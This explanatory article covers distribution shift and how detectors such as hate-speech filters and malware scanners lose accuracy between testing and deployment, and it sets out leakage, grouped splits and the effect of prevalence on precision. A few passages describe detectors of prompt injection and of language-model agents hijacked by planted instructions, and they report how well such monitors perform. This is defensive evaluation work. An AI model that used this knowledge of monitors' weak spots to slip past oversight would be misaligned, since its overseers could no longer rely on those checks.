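# Distribution Shift Between Evaluation and Deployment: Testing Whether a Detector Holds Across Topics, Platforms, Time and Regions

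## What is distribution shift, and how is a detector scored?

A detector gives each item a score and flags the item if the score passes a threshold. Spam filters, malware scanners and the classifiers that watch for misuse of a language model work this way. Developers usually measure a detector on labelled data from the past, then run it on data that arrive later, often from somewhere else. Distribution shift is a change between test and deployment in the items, the labels, or the way labels go with items. After such a change, the test score reflects conditions that no longer hold.

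Concern about distribution shift is older than today's language models. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) uses the example of an email spam filter that took a few years to build, during which the spam may have changed. In the book's opening chapter, Amos Storkey describes a network-intrusion detector that a consultancy trained on four-year-old data.

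### Scores and thresholds

A hypothetical social platform uses a filter to detect hate speech. The filter's target, meaning what it is meant to flag, is a hateful post. It gives each post a number between 0 and 1, higher for posts that look more hateful, and the platform sends every post above a threshold of 0.8 to its moderators. Lowering the threshold would catch more hateful posts but also flag more harmless ones, so most performance scores depend on both the detector and its threshold.

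Suppose annotators label 10,000 posts and find that 500 are hateful. The prevalence of hateful posts, also called the base rate, is 5%. At the chosen threshold, the filter flags 400 of the hateful posts and 190 of the 9,500 harmless ones.

| Score | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (true-positive rate) | share of targets that the detector flags | 400 / 500 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | share of non-targets that it flags | 190 / 9,500 = 2% |
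| Precision | share of flagged items that are targets | 400 / 590 = 68% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.73 |
| Error rate | share of all items on which its decision is wrong | 290 / 10,000 = 2.9% |

The harmonic mean is low if either precision or recall is low. A filter that flagged every post would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 5% and an F1 of about 0.1. The error rate is a less demanding measure, because a filter that flagged nothing would be wrong on only 5% of these posts.

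Two other scores, AUC and average precision, need no threshold and measure how well the detector ranks items. AUC is the chance that a random target scores higher than a random non-target. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, write it as an average over all such pairs, in which a pair counts 1 if the target scores higher and one half if the two tie. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. A common way to compute it is to go down the ranked list and average the precision at each target.

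For example, a detector might rank five posts, from highest score to lowest, as hateful, harmless, harmless, hateful, harmless. The hateful post has the higher score in four of the six possible pairs of a hateful and a harmless post, so the AUC is 0.67. Precision is 1/1 at the first hateful post and 2/4 at the second, so average precision is 0.75. Duplicating every harmless post would leave the AUC unchanged but lower average precision to 0.67, because average precision depends on the prevalence of hateful posts.

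### Held-out testing and cross-validation

A detector can memorise the posts in its training data, so its error on those posts is a poor guide to its error on others. Developers therefore hold some labelled posts back, train on the rest, and compute the scores on the held-out part. A single split leaves the result dependent on which posts happened to fall on which side. The usual remedy is k-fold cross-validation, which Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, set out as follows (with k = 10 in their experiments):

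1. Divide the n labelled posts at random into k folds of equal size. With 10,000 posts and ten folds, each fold holds 1,000.
2. Set one fold aside, train a filter on the other nine, and record its error on each post in the fold that it did not train on.
3. Do the same for every other fold, training a fresh filter each time. Every post now has one recorded error, e₁ to eₙ.
4. Average them: the estimate is (e₁ + … + eₙ) / n.

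The filter that goes live is usually an eleventh one, trained on all 10,000 posts, and no step of the procedure tests it. Bates and colleagues fully analysed one case, least-squares linear regression with normally distributed noise. They proved that, with the input features fixed, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. In that case, it estimates the average error of models trained on many data sets from the same population, and gives no information about whether this particular model is better or worse than that average.

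The usual margins of error can also be too narrow, because the ten filters share most of their training data and their errors are correlated. In a simulation by Bates and colleagues with 90 observations and 1,000 features, intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. O'Connell and Speiser have since derived an exact formula for the variance of the estimate, which holds for any model under mild conditions. K-fold cross-validation gives every observation equal weight in training and in testing, which makes the main part of the variance as small as any such scheme can make it.

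The statistics of cross-validation are fairly well understood, but all of these results assume that every item, past and future, is drawn independently from the same distribution.

### The distribution tested and the distribution met

The labelled data come from a distribution P over pairs (x, y), where x is a post and y is its label. Held-out testing and cross-validation both estimate the expected error on new draws from P. Leakage, where training includes information that would not be available in use, can make this estimate too low even for P. Deployment draws from a different distribution, Q, and the expected error under Q is the one that affects the platform's moderators.

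Shuffling the old posts and averaging the loss over them adds no data from Q. StatLect's *Domain shift* explains that the average loss on a randomly chosen test set is an unbiased estimate of the loss under the conditions in which the data were collected, but may be a biased estimate of the loss in production. Collecting more posts from P narrows the interval around the estimated loss on P, but doesn't remove any such bias.

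A small calculation gives an idea of the size of the problem. Suppose that the filter errs on 5% of familiar posts, meaning posts whose topics and vocabulary resemble its training data, and on 40% of unfamiliar ones. The test set is 90% familiar and 10% unfamiliar:

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%

After launch the mix is 40% familiar and 60% unfamiliar:

0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 40% = 26%

The overall error has tripled because a larger share of the posts is unfamiliar. The detector and its error rate on each sort of post have not changed. Every ten percentage points added to the unfamiliar share raise the overall error by 3.5 percentage points.

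If the platform knows the new mix, it can correct the estimate before launch by reweighting the old test results. Counting each familiar post 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 times and each unfamiliar one 0.6/0.1 = 6 times gives 26%. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proved that this kind of weighting makes leave-one-out cross-validation (one item per fold) almost unbiased again, provided that the rule connecting inputs to labels is the same in both settings and the ratio of the two input densities is finite and known. In a toy regression problem from the same paper, the training inputs clustered around 1 and the test inputs around 2. Choosing a tuning parameter by ordinary cross-validation gave a mean test error of 0.356, while the weighted version gave 0.077, close to the 0.069 obtained by choosing it using the true test error.

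But reweighting needs enough unfamiliar posts to give a precise estimate. A test set of 1,000 posts would hold only 100 unfamiliar ones, so the 40% is uncertain by about ten points either way and the reweighted 26% by about six. The unfamiliar posts in the test set must also be unfamiliar in the same way as those in deployment. If the test set has none of that kind, reweighting cannot account for them. *Validation beyond the random split*, a chapter from Stanford's MSE 125 course, gives an extreme example from air-quality forecasting. A linear model for Mono County, California, trained only on days with an index below 300, predicted 30 for a day on which the index reached 7,835. Testing on random folds of the ordinary days would not have revealed this problem, because every held-out day resembled the training days.

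### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution of posts and labels can be factored in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(x) describes which posts appear, and P(y) describes how common hateful posts are. P(y | x) is the probability that a given post is hateful, and P(x | y) describes what hateful and harmless posts look like. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines the main kinds of shift by which factor changes and which stays fixed.

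**Covariate shift** is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, when an election begins, the platform fills with posts about candidates and parties that were rare in the training data, but what counts as hateful stays the same. The 8.5% to 26% example is also covariate shift if the same posts would still get the same labels. Storkey's chapter points out that if a model had learned the correct P(y | x) everywhere, its predictions would not need to change. Covariate shift harms performance by increasing the share of posts for which the learned rule was already poor.

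**Label shift**, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, an organised harassment campaign might raise the share of hateful posts from 2% to 6% without changing how hateful posts read. The detector's scores keep the same distribution within each class, so recall, false-positive rate and AUC stay the same, while precision, F1 and average precision change.

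**Concept shift** is a change in P(y | x), so the same post now deserves a different label. In the strict definition, P(x) stays fixed. For example, a harmless number or emoji becomes a coded slur, or the platform widens its policy to cover a group it had left out. Some old labels are then wrong, and a larger historical test set would only repeat those errors. Moreno-Torres and colleagues regard concept shift as the hardest of the three.

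Real problems don't always fit these definitions neatly. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve covariate shift for problems in which the features cause the label, and label shift for those in which the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Hate speech fits both descriptions, because an author's hostility produces the words and an annotator's reading of the words produces the label.

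The choice between assuming label shift and assuming covariate shift matters, but unlabelled posts may not show which is right. Suppose a phrase occurs in 10% of hateful posts and 1% of harmless ones. If 2% of all posts are hateful, a post with the phrase has a 17% chance of being hateful. If prevalence rises to 6% and nothing else changes, that chance rises to 39%. This pure label shift changes P(y | x) even though the definition of hate stays the same. A platform that looks only at unlabelled posts sees the phrase's share of traffic rise from 1.2% to 1.5%. A covariate shift could produce the same rise if the phrase became more popular but posts containing it still had a 17% chance of being hateful. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) notes that, in general, it may be impossible to know beforehand whether label shift, covariate shift or something in between has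 occurred, and that the two assumptions tend to lead to conspicuously different estimates.

### Where the terms came from, and how the kinds mix

The terms for distribution shift come from two literatures that developed separately. Research on learning from data streams has used "concept drift" since at least the 1980s. *Beyond incremental processing* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986) describes a program that follows concepts as they change over time, and gives the example of weather signs that stop predicting rain for months after a volcanic eruption. On the statistical side, Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced "covariate shift" in 2000, and a 2009 book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues introduced "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distributions in training and test.

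The two sets of terms do not match. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution over time, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) still uses the term that way. A paper on concept drift may therefore be about new topics or a change in prevalence, with no change in what any post means.

In practice, the kinds of shift usually occur together. When the platform opens in another country, its users discuss other subjects, hateful posts are more common or less common, and what counts as hate speech differs with local law and custom. Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote that changes in both factors at once appear more rarely than the pure kinds, but they gave no count. They also considered such combinations impossible to solve at the time, which may be why researchers studied them less. A later review,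 *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), defines drift as any change in the joint distribution, partly on the grounds that concept drift usually comes with covariate and prior probability shift.

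## Why does cross-validation on historical data overstate performance?

Leakage can make a cross-validation score too high, for example when the detector has already learned from the labels of the posts used to test it. This is a mistake in the procedure, and correcting it removes the error.

The score can also be too high even when the developer has made no mistake. Random folds contain much the same authors, topics and sources, while posts that arrive after launch have less in common with the training data.

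Many writers use "leakage" for both a faulty validation procedure and a mismatch between the folds and deployment. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, count a test set from the wrong distribution as one type of leakage. But the two problems need different checks. A developer can find a faulty procedure by reading the code, but must know where the detector will run to find a mismatch.

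### Two hate-speech detectors

A well-documented case from hate-speech detection had both problems. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) re-examined the two systems with the best published scores on Twitter data. Badjatiya and colleagues had reported an F1 of 93% in 2017, and Agrawal and Awekar 94% in 2018. Both teams used Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy's collection of about 16,000 tweets labeled sexist, racist or neither. Arango and colleagues could still retrieve 14,949 of them, and they got almost the same scores by following the original code.

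Badjatiya and colleagues trained a neural network on labelled tweets to represent each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, then trained a set of decision trees to classify each tweet from the average of its words' embeddings. They cross-validated only the decision trees. The network had already been trained on every tweet and its label, so the embeddings carried information about the labels in each test fold. When Arango and colleagues learned the embeddings from the training folds alone, macro F1 (the plain average of the F1 scores for each class) fell from 93.1% to 73.1%.

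Agrawal and Awekar's error was in how they dealt with the shortage of hateful tweets. They put three copies of each one into the data, and only then split the data into training and test sets. Arango and colleagues calculated how often a hateful tweet would land on both sides if 15% of the data went into the test set:

3 × 0.15 × 0.85² + 3 × 0.15² × 0.85 ≈ 38%

The first term covers one copy in the test set and two in training, and the second covers the reverse. This figure understates the problem because it includes tweets with no copy in the test set. A hateful tweet in the test set is new to the detector only if its other two copies are also in the test set, which has a probability of 0.15², or about 2%. The other 98% have a copy in the training data, so a program that only recognised repeats would catch nearly all the hateful tweets in the test set. Splitting before copying lowered macro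 F1 from 94.5% to 79.6%.

Arango and colleagues then trained both systems on the whole Waseem and Hovy collection and tested them on 9,000 tweets from the SemEval 2019 competition. The systems scored 47.5% and 47.2% macro F1 and found only about 13% of the hateful tweets. Leakage can't explain this further fall. Different labelling rules may explain part of it, since the competition covered hate against immigrants and women.

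Part of the explanation was that two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets in the Waseem and Hovy collection, and one of them had written nearly all the racist ones. Arango and colleagues calculated that a program that recognised these two users and ignored the content of every tweet would reach an F1 of 87%. When they split the data so that no user appeared in both the training and test sets, the two systems had macro F1 scores of 43.9% and 34.9% on the simpler task of separating hateful tweets from others.

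Those two scores come from a harsh test, since nearly all the hateful training tweets in one of the three partitions came from three people. Chaudhry and Lease (2020), in *You Are What You Tweet*, later ran ten-fold cross-validation with the corrected Badjatiya system on the 10,103 tweets still online, which included almost none of the racist ones. Macro F1 was 80.3% when they split by tweet and 61.1% when they split by user, a milder drop but still 19 points.

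Arango and colleagues also tried to repair the data by capping each user at 250 tweets per class and adding hateful tweets from another collection. This left 7,006 tweets, about half the original number. Training on this smaller set raised the two systems' F1 for hateful SemEval tweets from about 21% to 53% and 62%. In cross-validation with no user in more than one fold, the systems had macro F1 scores of 78% and 76%, but on SemEval they scored 52% and 54%. Even with the users separated, the folds still shared collection methods and labelling rules.

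### How common leakage is and how much it adds

Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews, from 17 fields, in which researchers had checked their own field for such errors. Every review found leakage, and the errors affected 294 papers in total. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. It includes a review of computer security research that found pitfalls in 22 of 30 papers.

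These counts do not give a rate for machine learning as a whole, since researchers may be more likely to review a field where they suspect problems. The reviewers probably also missed many cases, because most of them read only the papers. Arango and colleagues had to study the code closely to work out what the two hate-speech teams had done.

The effect of data leakage depends on its type. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran the same five-fold cross-validation with and without deliberate leakage on 2,047 tabular two-class data sets.

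| Leak | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Scaling or similar preprocessing on all the data | 0.005 or less |
| Using test data to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Choosing among model configurations by test score | 0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | 0.045 |
| Duplicated or oversampled rows | above 0.07 at the extreme |

Comparing many candidates on the same test set inflates the winner's score because the winner is chosen partly for its luck. Suppose ten filters each have a true accuracy of 80%, and a developer tests them on 500 posts. Chance alone moves each measured accuracy by about 1.8 points. If the filters' errors are independent, the best of the ten will score nearly 83% on average. Testing on 2,000 posts would halve this excess. In Roth's experiments, the gain from picking a lucky seed had vanished by 5,000 rows.

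Roth found that preprocessing on all the data was nearly harmless, but Badjatiya and colleagues' embeddings added 20 points to the score. This is probably because a scaler uses only each column's average and spread, while the embeddings came from a flexible model that had seen the test labels. Roth also leaves open whether the results apply to text and images.

Near-duplicates are harder to remove than exact copies. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) tests a detector for prompt injection, meaning text that smuggles instructions into a language model's input. The paper's prompts came from shared templates, so a random split put differently filled versions of the same template in both the training and test sets. The detector reached 100% accuracy on that split and 75.5% on a test set in which most attacks belonged to three types withheld from training. Some of that difference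 must come from the new types, which would be harder to detect even with fresh templates.

### A calculation with known and new groups

A group is a set of items that share an origin a detector may be able to recognise, such as one author's posts or one patient's scans. Suppose a platform's hate-speech filter is right on 97% of posts by authors in its training data and on 60% of posts by new authors.

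Random folds contain very few new authors. If someone wrote 20 of the labelled posts, the chance that all 20 land in the same fold is practically zero, so the filter has always trained on some of that person's posts. Only authors with one or two posts are likely to be new. If 99% of the posts in each test fold come from known authors, cross-validation gives:

0.99 × 97% + 0.01 × 60% = 96.6%

After launch, people join the platform and the known share falls to 80%:

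0.80 × 97% + 0.20 × 60% = 89.6%

As with the unfamiliar posts in the earlier example, only the mix has changed, and the error rate has tripled, from 3.4% to 10.4%.

A score can agree closely across folds and still overstate accuracy in deployment, although developers often take such agreement as a sign that the score is reliable. With ten folds of 1,000 posts, the accuracy in this example would typically vary by about 0.6 points from fold to fold, and the standard error of the average would be about 0.2 points. Accuracy in deployment is 7 points lower. The spread between folds reflects only random sampling and cannot reveal this gap, because every fold has the same share of posts from new authors, 1%. Roth's experiments also add to the evidence that the usual intervals are too narrow even for the old distribution, since nominal 95% intervals had an actual coverage of 55%.

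*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) reports such measurements for a small language model that sorts purchases into commodity categories. On a random split of one data set, accuracy was 54.0% for item descriptions that had appeared in training and 29.6% for new ones. Overall accuracy was 43.8%, which implies that about 58% of the test items were repeats. With later purchases as the test set, the two accuracies were similar, at 53.1% and 27.1%, and overall accuracy fell only to 40.4% because about half of the later purchases were still repeats. A large accuracy gap between known and new items therefore does little harm if most items in use are known.

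In the same data, accuracy on new groups also depends on which groups are new. When the researchers kept all items with the same description on one side of the split, accuracy was 40.4%, well above the 29.6% for novel items in the random split. This is probably because descriptions that are novel in a random split tend to be rare, while a split by description makes common ones count as new too. The 60% in the example would therefore have to come from authors who resemble the people who will join.

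### What grouped splits reveal

A grouped split puts all the items of a group in either the training set or the test set, so it measures performance only on new groups. Comparing its score with that of a random split is a quick test for dependence on the groups. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied research, lists a large difference between the two scores as a warning sign, along with a model's ability to predict the subject's identity from the features.

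Keeping related examples together sometimes lowers the score only slightly. On a second Twitter collection, Chaudhry and Lease measured a macro F1 of 69.9% when they split by tweet and 68.8% when they split by user. The hateful tweets in that collection came from many people, who wrote about two each, so a classifier could gain little by recognising authors. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested a detector of language models' false answers, using several questions about each scientist. Its AUC was 0.917 on a random split and 0.908 when all questions about a scientist stayed on the same side of the split.

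A summary score can also hide the difference between random and grouped splits. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared random splits of network traffic with grouped splits, which kept each recording session whole. With one set of features, the detector's recall for attacks was 93.7% on the random split and 79.7% on the grouped one, but macro F1 was 88% on both because the detector also raised more false alarms on the random split. When the features included timestamps, macro F1 was above 99% on both splits, because the calendar time of the recordings revealed which traffic was an attack even when sessions were kept whole.

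A grouped split therefore tests only whether a detector holds across the groups that the developer thought to separate. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used whole data sets as the groups. The detectors were probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, trained to recognise malicious prompts from a pool of 18 data sets. With one model, the AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when the test data set was absent from training. Many of the data sets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could do well by recognising the source. Using a separate test set did not prevent this, and the AUC on the official test portions of six data sets was 0.997 because the probe had trained on other prompts from the same six.

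### The dispute over blocked splits

Ecologists have argued for years about whether it is always safest to hold out whole groups, because they often train a model on scattered field measurements and use it to fill in a map. Nearby places resemble each other, and a random split leaves most test points close to a training point, which can make the results too optimistic. Blocked or spatial cross-validation holds out whole areas instead.

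Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, argued for blocking using an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa. Their model predicted forest biomass from satellite, climate and terrain data. It explained 53% of the variation in random ten-fold cross-validation, but only 14% when they held out each of 44 regional clusters in turn. When they instead removed all training data within a set distance of each test point, the figure fell to about 15% at 50 km and almost nothing beyond 100 km. A model given only the coordinates did about as well as the full model, which suggests that the full model had mostly learned to identify locations.

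Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, replied that blocking measures the wrong quantity. A map covers the places near the field plots as well as the remote ones, and blocked folds test only the remote ones. To measure the resulting bias, they treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, which let them compute the real error of any model. They then drew 500 training samples under each of three sampling designs:

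- When the sample points were spread evenly or at random over the area, random cross-validation was nearly unbiased and the blocked methods overstated the error.
- When the points were clustered, random cross-validation understated the error, and the blocked methods still overstated it.

Wadoux and colleagues recommend testing on a new probability sample, in which every location has a known, non-zero chance of selection. This gives an unbiased estimate of performance even if some test points lie next to training points.

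The two sets of results are compatible because Ploton and colleagues' plots lay in dense clusters with large unsampled areas between them, and Wadoux and colleagues also found random folds too optimistic for data clustered this way. Roberts et al. (2017), who support blocking, warned that it can err in the opposite direction by forcing a model to extrapolate and so overstating the error of interpolation.

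Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, reran the Amazon simulation with additional designs. They recommend choosing folds so that the distances from test points to training points match those from places on the map to training points. These folds gave reliable estimates for random, biased and clustered samples. When the model had to predict for a new region, every form of cross-validation, including blocked cross-validation, was too optimistic.

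The hate-speech filter has the same problem, with authors in place of locations. Random folds give an accuracy of 96.6%, which is 7 points too high for a platform where 80% of posts come from known authors. Fully grouped folds give 60%, which is almost 30 points too low. Weighting the two accuracies by 80% and 20% gives the correct estimate, and the platform can measure those shares without labelling any posts.

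### When a random split is right

A random split is right when the labelled items are a random sample of the items the detector will process. For example, a platform might have a backlog of a million posts, label 10,000 of them at random, and run the filter on the rest. Authors, topics and reposts then recur between the labelled posts and the rest much as they do between folds. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise do not count dependence between training and test items as leakage if the claim concerns data with the same dependence. This exception does not cover copies the developer has added, because those will not recur in use.

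Recognising authors may even be desirable. Chaudhry and Lease point out that people who post hate speech often do so again, and that platforms have their past posts. Giving the detector up to 20 recent tweets by each author raised macro F1 on the Waseem and Hovy data from 80.3% to 87.6% when they split the data by tweet, but only from 61.1% to 63.6% when they split it by user. The gain may be overstated, because nothing ensured that these tweets were older than the one being classified. Chaudhry and Lease also argue that a random split is a poor test of the idea, because it gives the detector a history only for authors who happen to have tweets in the training data.

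Researchers largely choose their own data splits. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024, mostly on language processing. They report that random splits can give optimistic estimates and represent deployment poorly, and conclude that no single split is right for every purpose. The submission checklists of two leading venues, ACL and NeurIPS, include items on the details of the split, but by the review's coding, neither has an item on whether the test should sample typical inputs or deliberately seek out failures.

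Few detectors are used only on the backlog their data was sampled from. One that runs for months needs at least a forward split, in which the training data predates the test data. If the only change in use will be the share of data from known groups, the random and grouped scores give an upper and a lower limit for accuracy. Other changes can bring performance below both limits. Arango and colleagues' repaired systems, for example, scored about 77% on unseen users but little more than 50% on SemEval.

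## What happens to false alarms and thresholds when the target is rare?

A hate-speech filter can have the same recall and false-positive rate after launch as in testing and still send moderators mostly harmless posts if hateful posts are much rarer on the platform than in the test set. The false-positive rate often changes too, because the filter's scores shift while its threshold stays fixed.

### How precision depends on prevalence

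Let π be the prevalence of hateful posts, R the filter's recall and F its false-positive rate. Out of N posts, πN are hateful, and the filter correctly flags πRN of them. The other (1 − π)N are harmless, and it wrongly flags (1 − π)FN. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so N cancels:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

For a filter with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, 100,000 posts give these results:

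| Prevalence | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 0.7% | 630 | 993 | 38.8% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |

Between the last two rows the number of false alarms hardly changes. Precision falls because there are fewer hateful posts to find.

Dividing correct flags by false alarms gives a simpler relation:

correct flags / false alarms = π / (1 − π) × R / F

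Here R/F is 90, so the filter raises one false alarm per correct flag when about one post in 91 is hateful. When the target is rare, reducing F increases precision far more than raising R does. At a prevalence of 0.1%, raising R to 100% would increase precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%, while reducing F to 0.1% would increase it to 47%.

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several detectors. When 1% of images are synthetic, the single detector's precision is 57% and the ensemble's is 13%, because the ensemble's false-positive rate is 9.4 times as high. These figures imply that the ensemble caught only about 6% more synthetic images than the single detector.

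Psychologists call the neglect of prevalence the base-rate fallacy, for which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites a 1980 paper by Maya Bar-Hillel. Avoiding it requires measuring prevalence in the same unit the detector judges. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, mentions a count of 53 papers with faulty references among 4,841 at one conference, about 1%. But the checkers judge single references, and the share of those that are faulty must be well below 1%. Even if 2% of references were faulty, about 24 of every 25 flags by GPT-5.1 would be false alarms.

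### Why balanced test sets hide the problem

Developers add extra targets to a test set because a random sample can contain too few to measure recall. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 10,000 posts has only about ten hateful ones. A set that is half hateful gives better estimates of recall for the same labelling effort, but the precision measured on it applies only to a platform where half of all posts are hateful. Representative samples, such as the HateDay collection of tweets discussed in a later section, keep the natural prevalence.

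*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors meant to catch language-model agents that an attacker has redirected, for example through instructions planted in an email. In the test sets that contained both normal and anomalous items, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the items. None of the evaluations varied that share.

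Abbasi and colleagues then tested simple detectors of their own on 831 hijacked sessions and 825 others. One had an AUC of 0.879, a recall of 77.1% and a false-positive rate of 19.2%, so about 80% of its flags in this test set were correct. If only 2% of sessions were hijacked, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each correct flag. Another detector's AUC was slightly higher, at 0.936, but its false-positive rate was 4.5% and its precision at 2% prevalence was 23.8%.

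This conversion assumes that the non-targets in deployment resemble those in the test. The detector with an AUC of 0.879 flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are hard to tell from attacks. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 11.7% if all non-targets were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard. A converted precision should therefore be reported with both the prevalence and the mix of non-targets it assumes. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, already reports precision at a chosen prevalence.

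### Which scores change with prevalence

*Model validation in machine learning* has a constructed example in which the same classifier scores two groups. Each group has 100 targets, but one has 100 non-targets and the other has 1,900. Within each class, the scores have the same distribution in both groups.

| Score | 50% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 68% | 68% |
| False-positive rate | 4% | 4% |
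| AUC | 0.934 | 0.934 |
| Precision | 94.4% | 47.2% |
| F1 | 79.1% | 55.7% |
| Average precision | 0.918 | 0.463 |

The first three scores stay the same because recall and the false-positive rate each use only one class, and AUC compares one random item from each class. The other three change because they depend on how common each class is. The error rate can appear to improve, falling from 18% to 5.4% in this example.

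*Metrics reloaded* (2022) notes that a detector that guesses has an average precision about equal to the prevalence. In a random ranking, the expected share of targets among the top items is the same as in the whole set. The 0.463 in the table is therefore a good result, about nine times what guessing would give, even though guessing would give 0.5 on the balanced group. This makes it misleading to compare average precision across data sets with different prevalence.

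One remedy is to recompute average precision at a common prevalence. Abbasi and colleagues calculated precision at every threshold from the recall, the false-positive rate and the chosen prevalence, then averaged these precisions, weighting each by the increase in recall. For their detector with an AUC of 0.879, average precision was 0.523 at 10% prevalence, 0.232 at 2% and 0.156 at 1%. In an earlier version, they had discarded targets until 2% of the test set were targets, which made the margin of error about two and a half times as wide.

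Researchers disagree about whether average precision or AUC is the better summary for rare targets. *Metrics reloaded* describes a rare-class simulation in which an AUC of 0.95 suggests near-perfect discrimination while average precision is 0.32, and it regards the lower number as more intuitive. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) replies that a lower number is not in itself a reason to prefer a metric, and that dependence on prevalence is generally undesirable when comparing models. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) proves that AUC equals accuracy averaged over a range of class balances, but the user does not choose the range, and it differs from model to model. For a platform that has already fixed its threshold, recall and the false-positive rate at that threshold are more useful than either summary.

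A fall in F1 can reflect both a change in prevalence and a change in the detector's error rates. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, trained a fake-news detector and tested it on articles about other topics, where 12% were fake instead of 46%. F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81. When Verma randomly removed real articles to bring the share of fakes back to 46%, F1 was 0.94. He attributed most of the fall to prevalence and a badly placed threshold.

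The published figures suggest that the two changes made each other worse. Recall fell from 98.8% to 95.0%, and the figures imply that the false-positive rate rose from 0.6% to about 5.5%. With 46% fakes, these new rates give the F1 of 0.94. The drop in prevalence alone would have lowered F1 only to about 0.97. In a separate test on later articles, 11% of them fake, F1 was 0.98. Verma also wrongly describes average precision as unaffected by prevalence. Part of its fall from 0.9995 to 0.9475 is due to the rarer target.

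### Why a fixed threshold stops delivering its false-positive rate

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves it unchanged (Roberts, Hazan and colleagues, 2023, *The curious case of the test set AUROC*). For example, if every score rises by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, but more harmless items cross a fixed threshold. A detector can therefore have the same AUC on two data sets and need very different thresholds.

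When the false-positive rate is low, a small upward shift in scores can multiply it. Suppose the scores of harmless files follow a normal curve, and the developer sets the threshold so that 0.1% of them exceed it. If all scores rise by 0.4 standard deviations, the false-positive rate becomes 0.36%, and if they rise by 0.6, it becomes 0.64%.

Changes of this size occurred in a drift experiment on Windows malware by Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*. The data were 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless files from August 2019 to September 2020. Canale trained a set of decision trees on the first three months, chose a threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1% on the training period, and tested each later month separately. A second version retrained the detector every month. Canale gives figures for six of the months:

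| Month | AUC, fixed | False-positive rate, fixed | False-positive rate, retrained | Recall, fixed | Recall, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2019 | 0.9993 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Jan 2020 | 0.9995 | 0.35% | 0.34% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| Feb 2020 | 0.9986 | 0.62% | 0.03% | 98.6% | 95.9% |
| May 2020 | 0.9998 | 0.05% | 0.08% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| Jul 2020 | 0.9995 | 0.06% | 0.19% | 96.2% | 99.5% |
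| Sep 2020 | 0.9997 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 96.2% | 99.5% |

The fixed detector's AUC never fell below 0.9986. It was slightly higher in January than in November, even though January's false-positive rate was seven times November's. This increase is unlikely to be due to chance, because an average month had about 5,500 harmless files, so a rate of 0.1% means five or six false alarms and 0.62% means about 34. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, an increase from 0.1% to 0.62% would cut precision from about 50% to 14%.

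Monthly retraining kept the false-positive rate between 0.03% and 0.19% in every month except January, when it made almost no difference, probably because the harmless files that caused the false alarms were unlike those of earlier months. In February it removed nearly all the excess false alarms but also lowered recall by almost three points. By May the false-positive rate at the fixed threshold was below 0.1% again without any intervention, and from then on retraining mainly improved recall. Canale recommends monitoring how often the detector raises alerts at its threshold, as well as the AUC.

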